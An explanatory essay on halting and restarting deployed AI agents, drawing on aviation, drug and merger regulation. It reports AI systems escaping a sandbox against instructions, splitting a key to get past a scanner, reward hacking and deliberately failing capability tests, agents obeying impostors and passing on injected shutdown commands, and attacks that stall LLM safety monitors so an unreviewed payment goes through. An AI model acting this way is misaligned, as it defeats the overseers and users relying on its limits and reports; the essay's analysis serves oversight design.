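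For agentic systems, the pattern is the opposite. Among the 35 incidents in which such a system lacked something needed for a halt, technology was missing in 30 and authority in 5. However, Perez did not plan this comparison in advance, and the models' judgments about autonomy were among their least reliable. The 30 technical cases also include 15 vehicles and 8 robots but only 6 software agents. They show that it can be hard to stop a car in time, but they may not tell us much about stopping software agents, such as one that pays invoices.

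Still, the result suggests that a deployer should confirm it can technically stop an agent before deciding who may order a halt, because a named officer cannot stop the agent without a working control.

### Why people don't use the authority they have

Giving people the authority to order a halt does not ensure that they will use it. The 340 unused halts show this, as does the fact that pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, even though the rules require it. One likely reason pilots continue is that most unstable approaches end in an ordinary landing, which makes the rule seem overcautious. Abandoning an approach also uses fuel and time and requires an explanation.

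The finance director faces similar incentives. If she halts the agent, suppliers complain that afternoon and she has to explain the halt. If she waits, the problem will probably be minor. Her attention may also fade if she doesn't have to intervene for months, a problem Perez notes in research on human oversight.

People may also hesitate because they expect to be blamed whether or not they order a halt. Perez cites the term "liability sponge", which Elish and Hwang coined for a person who absorbs the blame for a system without controlling it. A clerk who can halt an agent but cannot see its records is in this position. She cannot tell whether a halt is justified, but people will ask afterwards why she didn't order one.

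Aviation has responded with automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore. A company can go further by making a halt the default. For example, if three account numbers change in one morning, the bank could hold all payments to new accounts until the director releases them. She still has the final say, but she now has to take responsibility for continuing payments rather than for stopping them.

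### What developers have promised

Many AI developers have published safety policies, but these mostly concern models that they have not yet released. A deployer therefore may not be able to rely on the developer to stop a deployed model that becomes dangerous.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies. Nine set conditions for halting plans to deploy a model, and eight for halting its development. The usual condition is that a model acquires a dangerous capability before the company has adequate safeguards. Meta, for instance, says it will stop development if a model reaches Meta's critical risk threshold and the company cannot reduce the risk.

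Companies can also change these promises. When METR made its comparison in December 2025, Anthropic's policy was among those that set conditions for halting both development and deployment. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to Perez, version 3.4, from July 2026, distinguishes three scenarios based on what competitors are doing and commits Anthropic in two of them to "delay AI development and deployment as needed".

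A reasonable argument for the change is that if one careful company pauses while its rivals continue, the pause may not make anyone safer and could leave less careful companies in the lead. But a promise that depends on having a lead protects least when competition is closest, which is also when a company is most tempted to cut corners. The words "as needed" also leave the decision to Anthropic.

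Perez makes a broader criticism, claiming that no frontier developer's framework provides for halting a model that is already running. By his reading, Anthropic's policy concerns delaying development and deployment, Google DeepMind responds to unacceptable risk by withholding a model from deployment, and OpenAI commits at its highest risk level to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

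In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached that level for cybersecurity. It paused internal activities involving Astra that did not meet its strengthened security controls and moved the model to isolated test environments. This halted some uses of a running model, but OpenAI's framework had not set out such a halt in advance.

Perez's statement is too strong as a claim about the whole industry. He examined documents from four companies, while METR lists twelve with safety policies. For Microsoft, he used its general Responsible AI Standard from 2022 rather than the separate framework for frontier models that METR reviewed. Even that older standard provides for a kind of halt. If evidence at any point shows that a system is unfit for a particular purpose, the developer must fix the shortcoming, stop offering the system for that purpose, or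 discontinue it. The option to discontinue clearly applies to systems in use.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models is a stronger counterexample, which Perez also discusses. Companies that sign this voluntary code agree to withdraw or recall a model, where necessary, if its systemic risks are not acceptable. The company itself decides whether they are acceptable. So some developers may have promised to withdraw a released model even though their own frameworks don't mention withdrawal.

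Developers also sometimes stop work without having promised to. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed two such halts that it had not announced at the time. In February it had undone part of a model's training after finding reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores by exploiting flaws in its tasks, and in April it had frozen some of its training environments. Both halts were in development, but they show the difficulty for customers, who cannot plan around decisions they don't hear about.

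The invoice company therefore needs a contract that specifies when its provider will stop the model, how quickly, and whom the provider will tell. It should not rely on the provider's published policy for this.

### Halts that serve the person who orders them

People with authority to halt a system can use that authority for their own ends. Perez's study does not measure how often this happens, so the following cases are invented.

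The head of the payments team expects the agent to replace half his staff. During its trial month, he halts it every Friday over small mismatches the clerks could have fixed in minutes. Each halt creates a backlog, and at the end of the month he presents the backlog as proof that the agent is unreliable.

The company should let him keep the power to halt the agent, because he may be the first to notice a real fault. The better safeguard is *recusal*, where a person with a stake in a decision leaves it to somebody else. He can still order a halt at once, but a manager from another department reviews it within the hour and decides whether it continues. The trial report should also separate delays caused by the agent from those caused by the halts.

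Recusal should apply equally to people who benefit from keeping the agent running. If the director's bonus depends on savings from the agent, she should not be the only person who can halt it, and she should not vote on restarting it.

A halt can also shift blame. Suppose the director weakens the rule for new accounts in March to speed up payments, and the agent pays a thief in April. She halts the agent and tells the board that the model has failed. The halt is justified, but her explanation makes the provider look responsible for her decision to weaken the rule.

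Written reasons help with this. Within an hour of a halt, the person who ordered it should record what she saw, what she stopped and what she thinks went wrong. Two or three sentences are enough, and she must write them after the halt so that paperwork never delays it. Someone else should then compare her account with the agent's records and the history of changes to its rules. A dishonest manager can still write a false reason, but she has to commit to it before she knows what the investigation will find.

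Written reasons also protect people who act honestly. If a clerk's note shows that she halted the agent because five account numbers had changed, nobody can later claim she did it on a whim, even if all five changes turn out to be genuine.

### When the supplier controls the switch

The provider's power to shut down the model is a valuable safeguard, but the provider can also use it as leverage over customers. Suppose that two weeks before the invoice company's contract expires, the provider says that a security concern may force it to suspend the agent, but that customers on the more expensive plan will not be affected. The concern could be real if the expensive plan runs on separate, safer servers, or it could be a way to raise the price.

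A *safety halt* responds to a hazard, while a *commercial cut-off* responds to a business interest, such as an unpaid bill or competition with the customer. A provider may be entitled to do either, but it should not present one as the other. The company can ask four questions to tell them apart:

| Question | Safety halt | Commercial cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Who loses access? | Every customer exposed to the hazard | One customer, or those on a certain plan |
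| What stops? | The dangerous function, where the provider can isolate it | Often the whole service |
| What evidence does the provider give? | A fault or attack that someone else can check | A contract term, or a vague reference to risk |
| What would restore access? | A repair or a successful test | A payment, a new contract or a change of owner |

No single answer is conclusive. California's AI Transparency Act, for example, sometimes requires a provider to cut off one customer while others keep using the system. The provider must revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has modified the system so that it can no longer include the required disclosure in the content it generates. Although this looks selective, the law defines the reason in advance and anyone can check whether it applies.

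Apple's dispute with the games company Epic shows how a company can use a warning for commercial purposes. A court had ordered Apple to let app developers link to outside payment pages. Apple allowed the links but charged a commission on the purchases and showed users a warning screen before the payment page. The court found that Apple had designed the screen to deter people from continuing, and held it in contempt. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding but narrowed the remedy, and the Supreme Court has agreed to hear part of the case.

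Courts are usually too slow to help a customer that has lost access. Perez expects disputes over whether a service may block an AI agent to start from cases like hiQ's against LinkedIn. LinkedIn blocked hiQ, which automatically collected data from LinkedIn's website. hiQ obtained a preliminary order against the block, and an appeals court upheld the order twice. In November 2022, more than five years after the dispute began, a court upheld LinkedIn's contractual ban on such collection, and hiQ agreed to stop. The invoice company could not wait five years to pay its suppliers, even if it eventually won.

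The law may also leave unclear which company has to act in an emergency. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, can take over the provider's legal duties, though the original developer may still run the model. Perez points out that the duty to act can therefore move to the company less able to stop the system. The Act requires a provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on technical access and assistance, but not on what they owe each other during a halt.

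To fill these gaps, the contract should treat the two kinds of interruption differently. For a commercial cut-off, it could require 60 days' notice and continued access to the company's data. For a safety halt, the provider should be free to act immediately, but should have to explain the hazard in writing within a day, limit the halt to the affected functions where possible, and say what must happen before service resumes. Requiring notice for safety halts would protect the customer's business but leave people exposed to the hazard in the meantime.

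A second supplier protects the company if the provider ignores the contract or goes out of business. Whether it is worth the cost depends on how likely a cut-off is. If the company loses its agent for ten working days and falls behind by 90 invoices a day, it will pay 900 invoices late, which comes to £45,000 at the earlier invented cost of £50 each. If keeping a second supplier ready costs £12,000 a year and would prevent the whole loss, it pays for itself only if the chance of such a cut-off is above about 27% a year.

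Many companies would consider that chance unrealistically high. A long notice period may suit them better, since it gives them time to find a replacement without paying for one in advance. However, the calculation omits another benefit of a second supplier. A provider has less to gain from threatening to switch off the service if it knows its customer can leave within a day.

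## Ending a halt: reviews, time limits and conditions for restart

The disruption a halt causes depends largely on how long it lasts, as does its usefulness to anyone who ordered it for the wrong reasons. Existing rules give a deployer little help in deciding when to end one. Perez surveyed forty AI laws, standards and company policies and found none that specifies who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence.

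### From the halt to the restart

Once the finance director has brought the invoice agent to a safe state, the company must do six things before relying on the agent again.

| Step | Who should do it | What it should produce |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the evidence | IT staff, from an account the agent cannot use | Copies of the logs, the agent's instructions and memory, and the model version |
| Find the cause | The provider, with the clerks who saw the failures | A written explanation that fits every known failure |
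| Repair the fault | The provider | A new version and a list of what changed |
| Check the repair | Somebody who neither built the agent nor ordered the halt | Test results to compare with the restart condition |
| Restart in stages | Managers with no stake in the outcome | A limited return, with conditions for widening it |
| Watch | The clerks | A record of every payment the repaired rule affected |

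Preserving the evidence comes first because immediate repairs may overwrite the version that failed. China's 2026 rules on human-like AI services require providers that stop a service over a major security threat to store the relevant records. Xiyue (2026), in *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, suggests spending the first six hours securing logs and separating what people observed from what they think it means. The proposal is one person's early draft, published to invite criticism, but it identifies a real problem. The company closest to the evidence also has the strongest reasons to settle quickly on a convenient explanation. The invoice agent's provider would prefer the explanation that a clerk changed a setting, while the director would prefer to blame the model.

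Xiyue also separates diagnosis from decision. An engineer can report that the repaired agent still misses one new account in 200, and how sure she is of that figure, but the managers who are accountable for those losses should decide whether the company accepts them.

The director should give evidence to the review but not decide it alone. If she halted the agent needlessly, she has a reason to keep finding hazards, because an early restart might look like an admission of error. She may also feel pressure to restart once suppliers start ringing her, and accept a weak repair. It helps to separate whether she was right to halt the agent, given what she knew at four o'clock, from whether the agent is safe to run now, since the answer to both may well be yes.

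O'Brien and colleagues recommend including people from outside the company in a review when the incident is severe and other developers' models are likely to have the same fault.

### Two groundings that ended on proof of a fix

On March 13, 2019, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, three days after its second fatal crash and before anyone had established the cause. The grounding lasted 20 months, the longest of a jetliner in American history, according to *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again* (Levin, 2020).

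The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) describes the work done in those months. Investigators and regulators identified seven safety issues. Boeing redesigned the flight-control software to use two computers at once. Evaluators tested how it behaved when parts failed and finished in August 2020. Crews from four airlines took part in pilot workload tests. The FAA audited the software twice and flew the modified aircraft, and regulators from Brazil, Canada and Europe helped it test the new pilot training. A separate board reviewed Boeing's changes throughout. Its members came from NASA, the Air Force, a government transport research centre and the FAA, and none had worked on the aircraft's original certification.

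The FAA lifted the grounding order on November 18, 2020. Its notice, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020), still required corrective action on each existing American aircraft before it flew again. Airlines also had to train their pilots and carry out maintenance. The FAA inspected in person each aircraft built during the grounding.

The grounding of the Boeing 787 followed a similar pattern on a smaller scale. The FAA grounded it in January 2013 after two incidents with lithium-ion batteries, and allowed each aircraft to fly again once its operator had modified the battery system by an approved method. Perez points out that neither grounding had an end date, and that the FAA did not require a completed accident investigation before either model returned to service. Ethiopia's investigation of the second 737 MAX crash was still open when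 the FAA lifted its order. A restart condition can therefore require proof that a repair removes the hazard without also requiring a full history of how it arose.

Flying magazine reports that victims' families and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader criticised the FAA's review of the 737 MAX and the agency's alleged closeness to Boeing. The independent board answers part of that objection, but the FAA had approved the original design, had members on the board, and made the final decision.

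Such proof would also go out of date sooner for an AI system than for an aircraft. An approved aircraft design stays much the same until somebody applies to change it, but an AI provider may replace the model behind an agent within a month. The restart approval should name the version that passed the tests and lapse when the provider substantially changes that version.

### OpenAI's long-horizon model

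In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal use of the model that had split an access key to get past a scanner. The model was designed to work alone for long periods, and earlier tests had not caught this kind of misbehaviour. In another case, it was told to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the benchmark it was working on called for posting them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, then posted the results on GitHub.

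OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks, and made it easier for users to see what the model had done. It restored limited access after the new safeguards missed only minor cases in a replay of earlier incidents. Anthropic likewise brought back Fable 5 in stages, after training a classifier to block the known bypass.

OpenAI's sequence resembles the FAA's, but its evidence is much weaker. The replay was small, and OpenAI notes that the model does not always attempt the same thing twice, so a good result does not prove that the safeguards worked. OpenAI also made the repair, designed the test and judged the result. In its account, OpenAI does not mention an outside reviewer or say how long the pause lasted.

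It reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after access returned, which is encouraging but covers only limited use. Limiting access was probably the most valuable part of the restart, because the replay could prove little and any remaining fault would affect fewer people.

### How many clean tests are enough

The director required the repaired agent to hold all five doctored invoices in a test before it could restart, which is a low bar. If the agent misses a share *f* of doctored invoices, and each result is independent, the chance that it holds *n* in a row is (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

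| Agent's true miss rate | Passes 5 tests | Passes 50 tests | Passes 299 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 59% | 0.5% | Almost never |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 61% | 5% |

An agent that pays one thief in ten would pass the director's test more than half the time. If she wants at most a 5% chance of passing an agent that pays one in a hundred, she needs 299 tests without a failure. The tests should also differ from one another, because 299 copies of the same forged letterhead would mostly test whether the agent catches that one forgery.

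Even a long test of a language model has limits. Perez cites research in which models deliberately failed tests of their abilities, including one that researchers had trained to hide a skill until it received a password. A model that recognises a test could presumably also behave better than usual during it.

The staged restart provides evidence that a test cannot, if each stage is long enough. Suppose the agent handles 120 invoices a day and, as in the halted queue, 3 in 40 go to new accounts. The repaired rule would then apply only nine times a day. A two-day trial would use it 18 times, and reaching 100 uses would take more than 11 working days. If the agent misses one new account in a hundred, those 100 uses have a 63% chance of revealing at least one miss. The company should therefore measure stages in relevant cases rather than days. Until the stage ends, the clerks can telephone every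 supplier with a new account to catch any miss before the company pays.

### Three rules for how long a halt lasts

If nobody has shown whether a halted system is safe or dangerous, the rule on how long a halt lasts determines whether it stays halted. In the table, "operator" means whoever wants to run the system again.

| Rule | Whom it favours | How the operator can exploit it | How the overseer can exploit it |
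|---|---|---|---|
| The halt lapses unless the overseer renews it with reasons | The operator, if the overseer is busy or careless | Release evidence slowly and wait for the deadline | Renew with the same paragraph each time |
| The halt lasts until the operator proves safety | The overseer, and anyone who gains from the halt | Choose easy tests and hide the failures | Keep raising the standard |
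| The halt ends at a deadline unless the overseer proves danger | The operator, who usually holds the evidence | Withhold logs the overseer needs for proof | Postpone the hearing that sets the deadline |

The Clean Air Act contains a version of the first rule. When a lawsuit is impractical, the US Environmental Protection Agency can issue an emergency order lasting up to sixty days. The aircraft groundings followed the second rule. The third resembles an ordinary trial, in which the side seeking a restriction has to make its case.

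It makes sense to require the operator to prove that the agent is safe before a restart, because the operator has the model, the logs and the engineers, and can investigate far more easily than a regulator or a customer. But however many tests the agent passes, a reviewer can always think of another. The requirement is therefore fair only if the reviewer has to say in advance which tests will be enough.

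Requiring the overseer to prove danger protects the operator from halts based on vague fears, but it works badly in the first days of an emergency, when the only evidence may be a warning. It also rewards an operator for keeping poor records. A company that chooses this rule should add that missing logs count against whoever was responsible for keeping them.

Perez proposes that emergency orders against companies that host AI systems expire after a short period unless the agency shows again that they are necessary. Each order would state its reasons, the conditions for resuming, and who may certify that they have been met. Affected companies could also ask for prompt review.

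A deployer could set a time limit on halts and shift the burden of proof to the provider once there is evidence of a fault. The director could halt the agent on suspicion alone, but the halt would lapse after 72 hours unless a second reviewer renewed it. If she identified a specific fault within that time, such as four payments that the agent should have held, the halt would continue until the provider passed the tests listed in the restart condition.

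### How a review stalls

Someone who wants to keep a system off may be able to do so by prolonging the argument over restarting it indefinitely, without having to win that argument.

The simplest way to abuse a time limit is to keep extending it. An overseer renews a three-day halt every three days, and no single renewal seems long enough to contest. Requiring reasons for renewal helps only if the overseer can't keep giving the same ones. With each renewal, the overseer should report what the reviewers have learned since the last one, what they still need to know, and who is working on it.

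An overseer can also evade an expiry rule by replacing the halt with a new one. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the Department of the Interior imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling, and a court blocked it. The department withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect. The court held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed that finding because the injunction covered only the first order, as Perez recounts. A time limit should therefore count all the days a system has been off because of the same hazard, even if they fall under separate orders.

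Reviewers can also prolong a halt by asking new questions in each round. For example, the provider answers ten questions about the invoice agent and then receives ten more. The reviewers could prevent this by sending all their questions at the start and adding one later only if they can name the new fact that prompted it. Banning later questions altogether would be dangerous, because investigations turn up new problems. Boeing submitted a new software design during the 737 MAX review, and the FAA could hardly have approved it using only the questions it had asked about the old one.

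Stalling is hardest to contest when the review never formally begins. If the company has "opened an inquiry" but nobody has appointed a reviewer, there is no decision to appeal and no deadline to miss. American aviation law requires the FAA to begin a proceeding immediately after an emergency order and, where practicable, to give it priority, as the FAA acknowledged when it ended the 737 MAX grounding. The law sets no deadline for finishing, which seems sensible when nobody yet knows how hard the repair will be. For the invoice agent, the overseer's time limit should run from the moment of the halt, so that any delay in appointing the reviewer counts against it.

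Under an expiry rule, a provider may also stall by handing over the important logs an hour before the deadline, knowing that nobody can read them in time. The second reviewer should be able to extend the halt by as long as the provider was late.

### Review clocks for drug trials and mergers

In American drug regulation, the effect of the regulator's silence depends on what has already happened. A company that wants to test a new drug on people submits its plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and may begin 30 days after the agency receives them, unless the agency objects. The FDA objects by issuing a *clinical hold*, an order that delays a trial or suspends one already under way. It must explain the hold in writing within 30 days.

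Once a hold is in place, a trial can no longer go ahead just because the FDA has not objected. When the company has submitted a complete response to the FDA's concerns, the agency has 30 days to lift the hold or give reasons for keeping it, but the trial stays on hold even if the agency misses that deadline. The 30 days do not begin until the response covers every issue the agency raised.

Merger law relies more heavily on approval by default. Companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the antitrust agencies and then usually wait 30 days. If the agencies do nothing, the companies may merge. An agency can also issue a *second request* for more documents and data. The wait then normally continues until 30 days after the companies have substantially complied, which can take months.

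Both the agency and the companies can affect how long the review takes. The agency can ask for a lot of material and dispute whether the companies have supplied it. The companies can withdraw their notification and refile it, which gives the agency another 30 days and may avoid a second request. They may also agree to wait longer than the law requires, because an agency short of time might otherwise sue to block the deal.

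Approval by default may let an application through only because the agency lacked the staff to review it in time. Companies can exploit this by filing when the agency is busiest. A deadline can also lead a cautious reviewer to refuse, or demand more documents, merely because she is not ready to approve. But if nothing can proceed until the agency responds, it faces no consequences for being slow. Merger law reduces the risk of default approval by letting agencies sue even after the waiting period has expired, although separating two merged companies is much harder than preventing the merger.

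Once somebody has found a specific fault in a halted AI system, the FDA's treatment of holds is the better model. The reviewer must answer by a fixed date, but the system stays off if the reviewer misses it. Approval by default, where the system restarts if the reviewer misses the date, suits a halt based only on suspicion, as long as the overseer can halt the system again if evidence appears later.

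### A 72-hour halt and its renewals

In an invented example, a halt costs a large company $40,000 an hour, so a 72-hour halt costs $2.88 million. If the person who ordered it renews it three times, the system stays off for 288 hours and the cost rises to $11.52 million.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the system is still dangerous after the first 72 hours. If it is, the engineers need the full 288 hours to repair it, and restarting it earlier causes harm *H*. The company could choose among three policies.

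*Routine renewal* keeps the system off for 288 hours in every case, which costs $11.52 million. It leaves no risk if the engineers use the time well.

*Strict expiry* restarts the system after 72 hours in every case. It costs $2.88 million plus a 10% chance of *H*.

*Reasoned renewal* sends the case to a second reviewer after 72 hours. Assume she recognises a dangerous system 90% of the time, and then keeps it off until the repair is done. She also wrongly renews the halt for a safe system 20% of the time, and corrects that mistake 72 hours later. The average cost of the extra time off is

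0.1 × 0.9 × $8.64 million + 0.9 × 0.2 × $2.88 million = $1.296 million.

The halt costs about $4.18 million on average, including the first 72 hours. The chance that a dangerous system restarts is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%.

| Average total cost if an early restart would cause harm of | Routine renewal | Strict expiry | Reasoned renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $11.5 million | $3.9 million | $4.3 million |
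| $100 million | $11.5 million | $12.9 million | $5.2 million |
| $1 billion | $11.5 million | $102.9 million | $14.2 million |

Strict expiry is cheapest when *H* is below $14.4 million, because a second review then costs more than the harm it prevents. Reasoned renewal is cheapest between $14.4 million and about $734 million. Above that, even a 1% risk is too expensive, and the company should keep the system off until the repair is done. As with the threshold rule, these averages are a poor guide if the harm would be irreversible.

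The hourly cost of a long halt may understate the damage, because some of it can continue after the halt ends. According to Perez, drilling rigs left the Gulf of Mexico after the moratorium, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. An AI provider could similarly lose customers permanently.

Routine renewal may also do worse in practice than in the table, because the example assumes that the engineers spend all 288 hours on the repair. If nobody works on the fault, the company pays $11.52 million and restarts the system with the same 10% risk it had on the third day. With $100 million at stake, the average cost would rise to $21.5 million, more than under strict expiry. Before renewing a halt, the second reviewer should ask what progress the engineers made on the repair in the last 72 hours.

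## Halts provoked by outsiders

Outsiders have no authority to halt a system, but they may be able to stop it by setting off or imitating a trigger, such as a passenger alarm or a burst of unusual payments. They often spend far less to do this than the people who depend on the service lose when it halts.

Attackers raise false alarms for different reasons. A competitor may want the service to stop, while a thief may want it to keep running and raise false alarms until the staff ignore them. A company that responds to the competitor by making its alarms harder to trigger may help the thief.

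### Passenger alarms and stranded robotaxis

Not all of Greater Anglia's 219 needless alarms in 2018 were attacks. Perez calls them malicious, as does Holden (2019) in *Warning from Greater Anglia about emergency cord pulling*. The Gazette (2019) says only that passengers used the alarm "without reason", and quotes the company's head of safety as saying that some people had recently pulled it because they had fallen asleep on the train.

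Between April 1 and September 4, 2021, passengers on the same trains activated the alarm 89 times, according to the East Anglian Daily Times. The activations caused nine cancellations and 1,032 minutes of delay, or about 12 minutes per activation. The company classed most of them as malicious, but 13% came from passengers who wanted help. A separate help button would probably work better for those passengers than the threat of a £1,000 fine, which might also discourage somebody with a real emergency.

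Strangers can stop a robotaxi even if it has no stop button. Taylor (2023) reported in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* that the activist group Safe Street Rebel immobilised Waymo and Cruise cars in San Francisco in the summer of 2023. The protesters placed an ordinary object on the car, which then stayed still until someone came to remove the object. They did this dozens of times within a few months, according to the University of Washington's Urban@UW (2023).

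Stopping was presumably the right response for a car with an unexpected object on its body, since the object might have blocked a sensor. The protesters exploited this precaution, and they needed much less effort to stop a car than the company needed to free it.

KSL TV reports that the group argued the cars were unsafe and took resources away from public transport, while Waymo called the protest "vandalism". At the time, officials were deciding whether to let driverless services expand. If they had judged the service's reliability by the number of stalled cars, the protesters could have made it look less reliable by stalling more of them. A regulator should count provoked stops separately but not ignore them, because a car that any passer-by can strand in traffic is a problem.

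### Forged stop commands

Some attackers impersonate the person entitled to order a halt. According to the Ukrainian transport news site CFTS, an unauthorised emergency stop signal sent over the Polish railway's radio network stopped more than 20 trains near Szczecin at about 11:30 p.m. on August 25, 2023, and traffic resumed at around 2 a.m. Similar signals stopped trains in other parts of the country that weekend. Police arrested two suspects, and a Polish security official alleged that the sabotage was in support of Russia, according to The Record's *Two suspects arrested following Poland railway hack*.

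The attack needed little skill. Schneier (2023), in *Remotely Stopping Polish Trains*, quotes the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik as saying, "Everybody could do this. Even teenagers trolling." A commenter on the post gave a reason for leaving a stop signal open to anyone, citing the novel *The Railway Children*, in which children prevent an accident by waving a red flag at a train without authorisation.

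At 11:23 p.m. on April 5, 2026, the control centre of Taiwan's high-speed railway received an alarm that appeared to come from a maintenance worker's handset. Three trains made emergency stops, and normal service resumed 20 minutes later, the Taipei Times (2026) reports. A second Taipei Times (2026) article, published four days later, counts four trains. The Next Web's *A student with a laptop and a radio stopped four high-speed trains* reports 48 minutes of disruption and adds that the railway had not changed its radio network's cryptographic keys in 19 years. Prosecutors suspect a 23-year-old student, who was released on bail, and the allegations are unproven.

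The staff stopped the trains before questioning the alarm. With trains travelling at up to 300 kilometres an hour, checking first would have been dangerous. When the staff contacted the sender, he contradicted himself and broke off the conversation. They then checked that every handset was in its place and working, which suggested that the signal had come from somewhere else. The disruption lasted 48 minutes, much less than the one near Szczecin in Poland, where the signal stopped far more trains.

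### An impostor and an AI agent

Someone can forge a command to an AI agent simply by sending a message under another person's name. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of agents that had their own email accounts, files and access to the chat service Discord. Perez's example of an agent that obeyed a stranger comes from this study.

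The impostor first changed his display name to the owner's in a channel where the agent had already refused his requests. This failed because the agent detected that his Discord user ID, which stays constant, had not changed. When he opened a new private channel under the same name, the agent had no record of the earlier conversation. It treated him as the owner and did what he asked, including deleting the files that held its memory and settings.

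The evidence for the shutdown itself is weaker. The study's summary says the agent complied with a system shutdown, but the caption to the published screenshot says only that it began preparing one. The file deletions would have disrupted the service either way.

Shapira and colleagues suggest storing the owner's fixed user ID in the agent's instructions. They call this a partial remedy because other services may not offer an identifier as hard to copy. It also leaves the decision to the model. A safer design would let the agent pass shutdown requests to a separate program that checks the sender's login before acting. A forged message could then cause at most a brief interruption.

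In another case, a researcher persuaded an agent to agree to leave its chat server. The agent had wronged him, and he began by asking it to remove personal details from its memory. As it complied, he demanded more, and after more than an hour it was still promising to leave. When the owner told it to stay, it agreed immediately. The researcher's first request was reasonable, but the wrong did not entitle him to shut the agent out of the server. A company can act on the justified part of a complaint without accepting the remedy the complainant demands.

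An agent can also pass on a forged command. In one case, an outsider planted instructions in a document that an agent treated as its rules, and the agent then emailed a second agent to try to shut it down. A company that runs several agents should therefore not accept a stop command just because one of them sent it.

### Attacks on the safeguards

Attackers can also provoke a halt by causing false positives, in which the safeguard that checks an agent's actions classifies something harmless as dangerous. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) summarises a 2024 attack that altered the template users' software added to each request. The safeguard then rejected most requests, although the users had asked for nothing unusual and did not know about the alteration. If a company's rules also end a task after several rejections, a few false positives can be enough to stop it.

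A safeguard can also stop a service by taking too long. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, tested safeguards in which a language model reviews each action before an agent may take it, much as the classifier in Claude Code does. They planted text in material the agents read, which made the safeguards analyse harmless actions at great length. The slowest check took more than 12 minutes, 148 times as long as usual. When several agents shared a safeguard, one affected agent kept the others waiting for about two minutes and reduced the work they completed by 23%.

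One experiment gave an agent ten tasks on a test shopping site. Without an attack, a check took 1.3 seconds on average and the agent completed five tasks. Under attack, the average rose to 35 seconds and it completed four. Zhou and colleagues then set a limit of 30 seconds per check and tried both possible defaults:

| When a check exceeded 30 seconds | Tasks completed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Allow the action | 6 of 10 | The agent submitted a payment that the safeguard had not reviewed |
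| Block the action | 3 of 10 | The safeguard blocked 34 of 55 actions |

With only ten tasks, the difference between five and six completions is probably meaningless. The unreviewed payment matters more. An attacker who can delay a check can get past the safeguard if the system lets unchecked actions through, or stop the service if it blocks them.

Zhou and colleagues found no remedy that solved the problem. A filter for detecting planted instructions missed the text, which read like ordinary prose. They also argue that a more capable model makes a worse safeguard here because it follows the planted text more faithfully, but their results don't consistently support this. In a comparison of three models, the same text slowed the older GPT-4o-mini by a factor of 28 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 by a factor of seven. A company probably can't solve the problem by choosing a stronger or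 a weaker model.

Zhou and colleagues say that the attacker wins whichever default the defender chooses, which is true if a single default must cover every action. A company could instead let the invoice agent match a delivery note after a slow check but hold any payment until a clerk has seen it. It could also treat the delay as a warning. If checks become thirty times slower whenever the agent reads one supplier's invoices, the company can set those invoices aside and continue with the rest. Zhou and colleagues tested neither measure, and an attacker who could plant text in many suppliers' invoices would weaken both.

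Attackers may also want control of the shutdown system. In 2017, malware called Triton infected the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers are separate from the ones that run the plant and shut it down when conditions become dangerous. Someone who controls them could stop the plant at will or, far worse, keep it running during an emergency.

The controllers detected an internal fault and shut the plant down, which led to an investigation that found the malware. FireEye, a security company that reported on the attack, concluded that the intruders had probably triggered the shutdown by accident. If the controllers had kept the plant running despite the fault, the intruders might have had more time to prepare something worse.

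The plant had no dangerous leak or excess pressure at the time, so an impatient manager could have called the shutdown a false alarm and restarted. An overseer who finds no hazard after a halt should still find out what triggered it. If nobody can explain why the invoice agent's monitor raised an alarm, somebody should check whether an intruder has changed the monitor.

### False complaints

Complaints can also act as triggers. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 requires online platforms to remove intimate images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. The law requires removing content rather than halting a system, but it raises the same problem, because a platform has to act on a stranger's claim before it can be sure the claim is true.

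Critics, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, fear that people will use the process to remove lawful material they dislike, such as news reports or satire. A platform may break the law by leaving up an image it should have removed, but the Act protects it from liability for removing a lawful one in good faith, so removal is the safer choice when the platform is in doubt. Unlike American copyright law, the Act gives the person who posted the image no formal way to contest its removal.

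Supporters reply that the Act covers a narrow category of images and sets conditions for requests. The requester must sign the request, identify the image and state a good-faith belief that the subject did not consent. Supporters also stress the need for fast removal, since people may copy an abusive image many times while a platform investigates.

The case for acting quickly is strong because a platform can restore a lawful image after removing it but cannot recall the copies of an abusive one. The case is weaker for material that loses its value within days, such as a report published just before an election. The critics' objection is therefore most convincing as an argument for a quick appeal after removal. A longer investigation before removal would protect lawful posts but harm people whose complaints are true.

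Article 23 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to stop processing notices from anyone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded ones. The platform must warn the person first, and the suspension may last only for a reasonable period. The platform must consider the number of unfounded notices, their share of the person's submissions, how serious the misuse is and, where possible, the person's intention.

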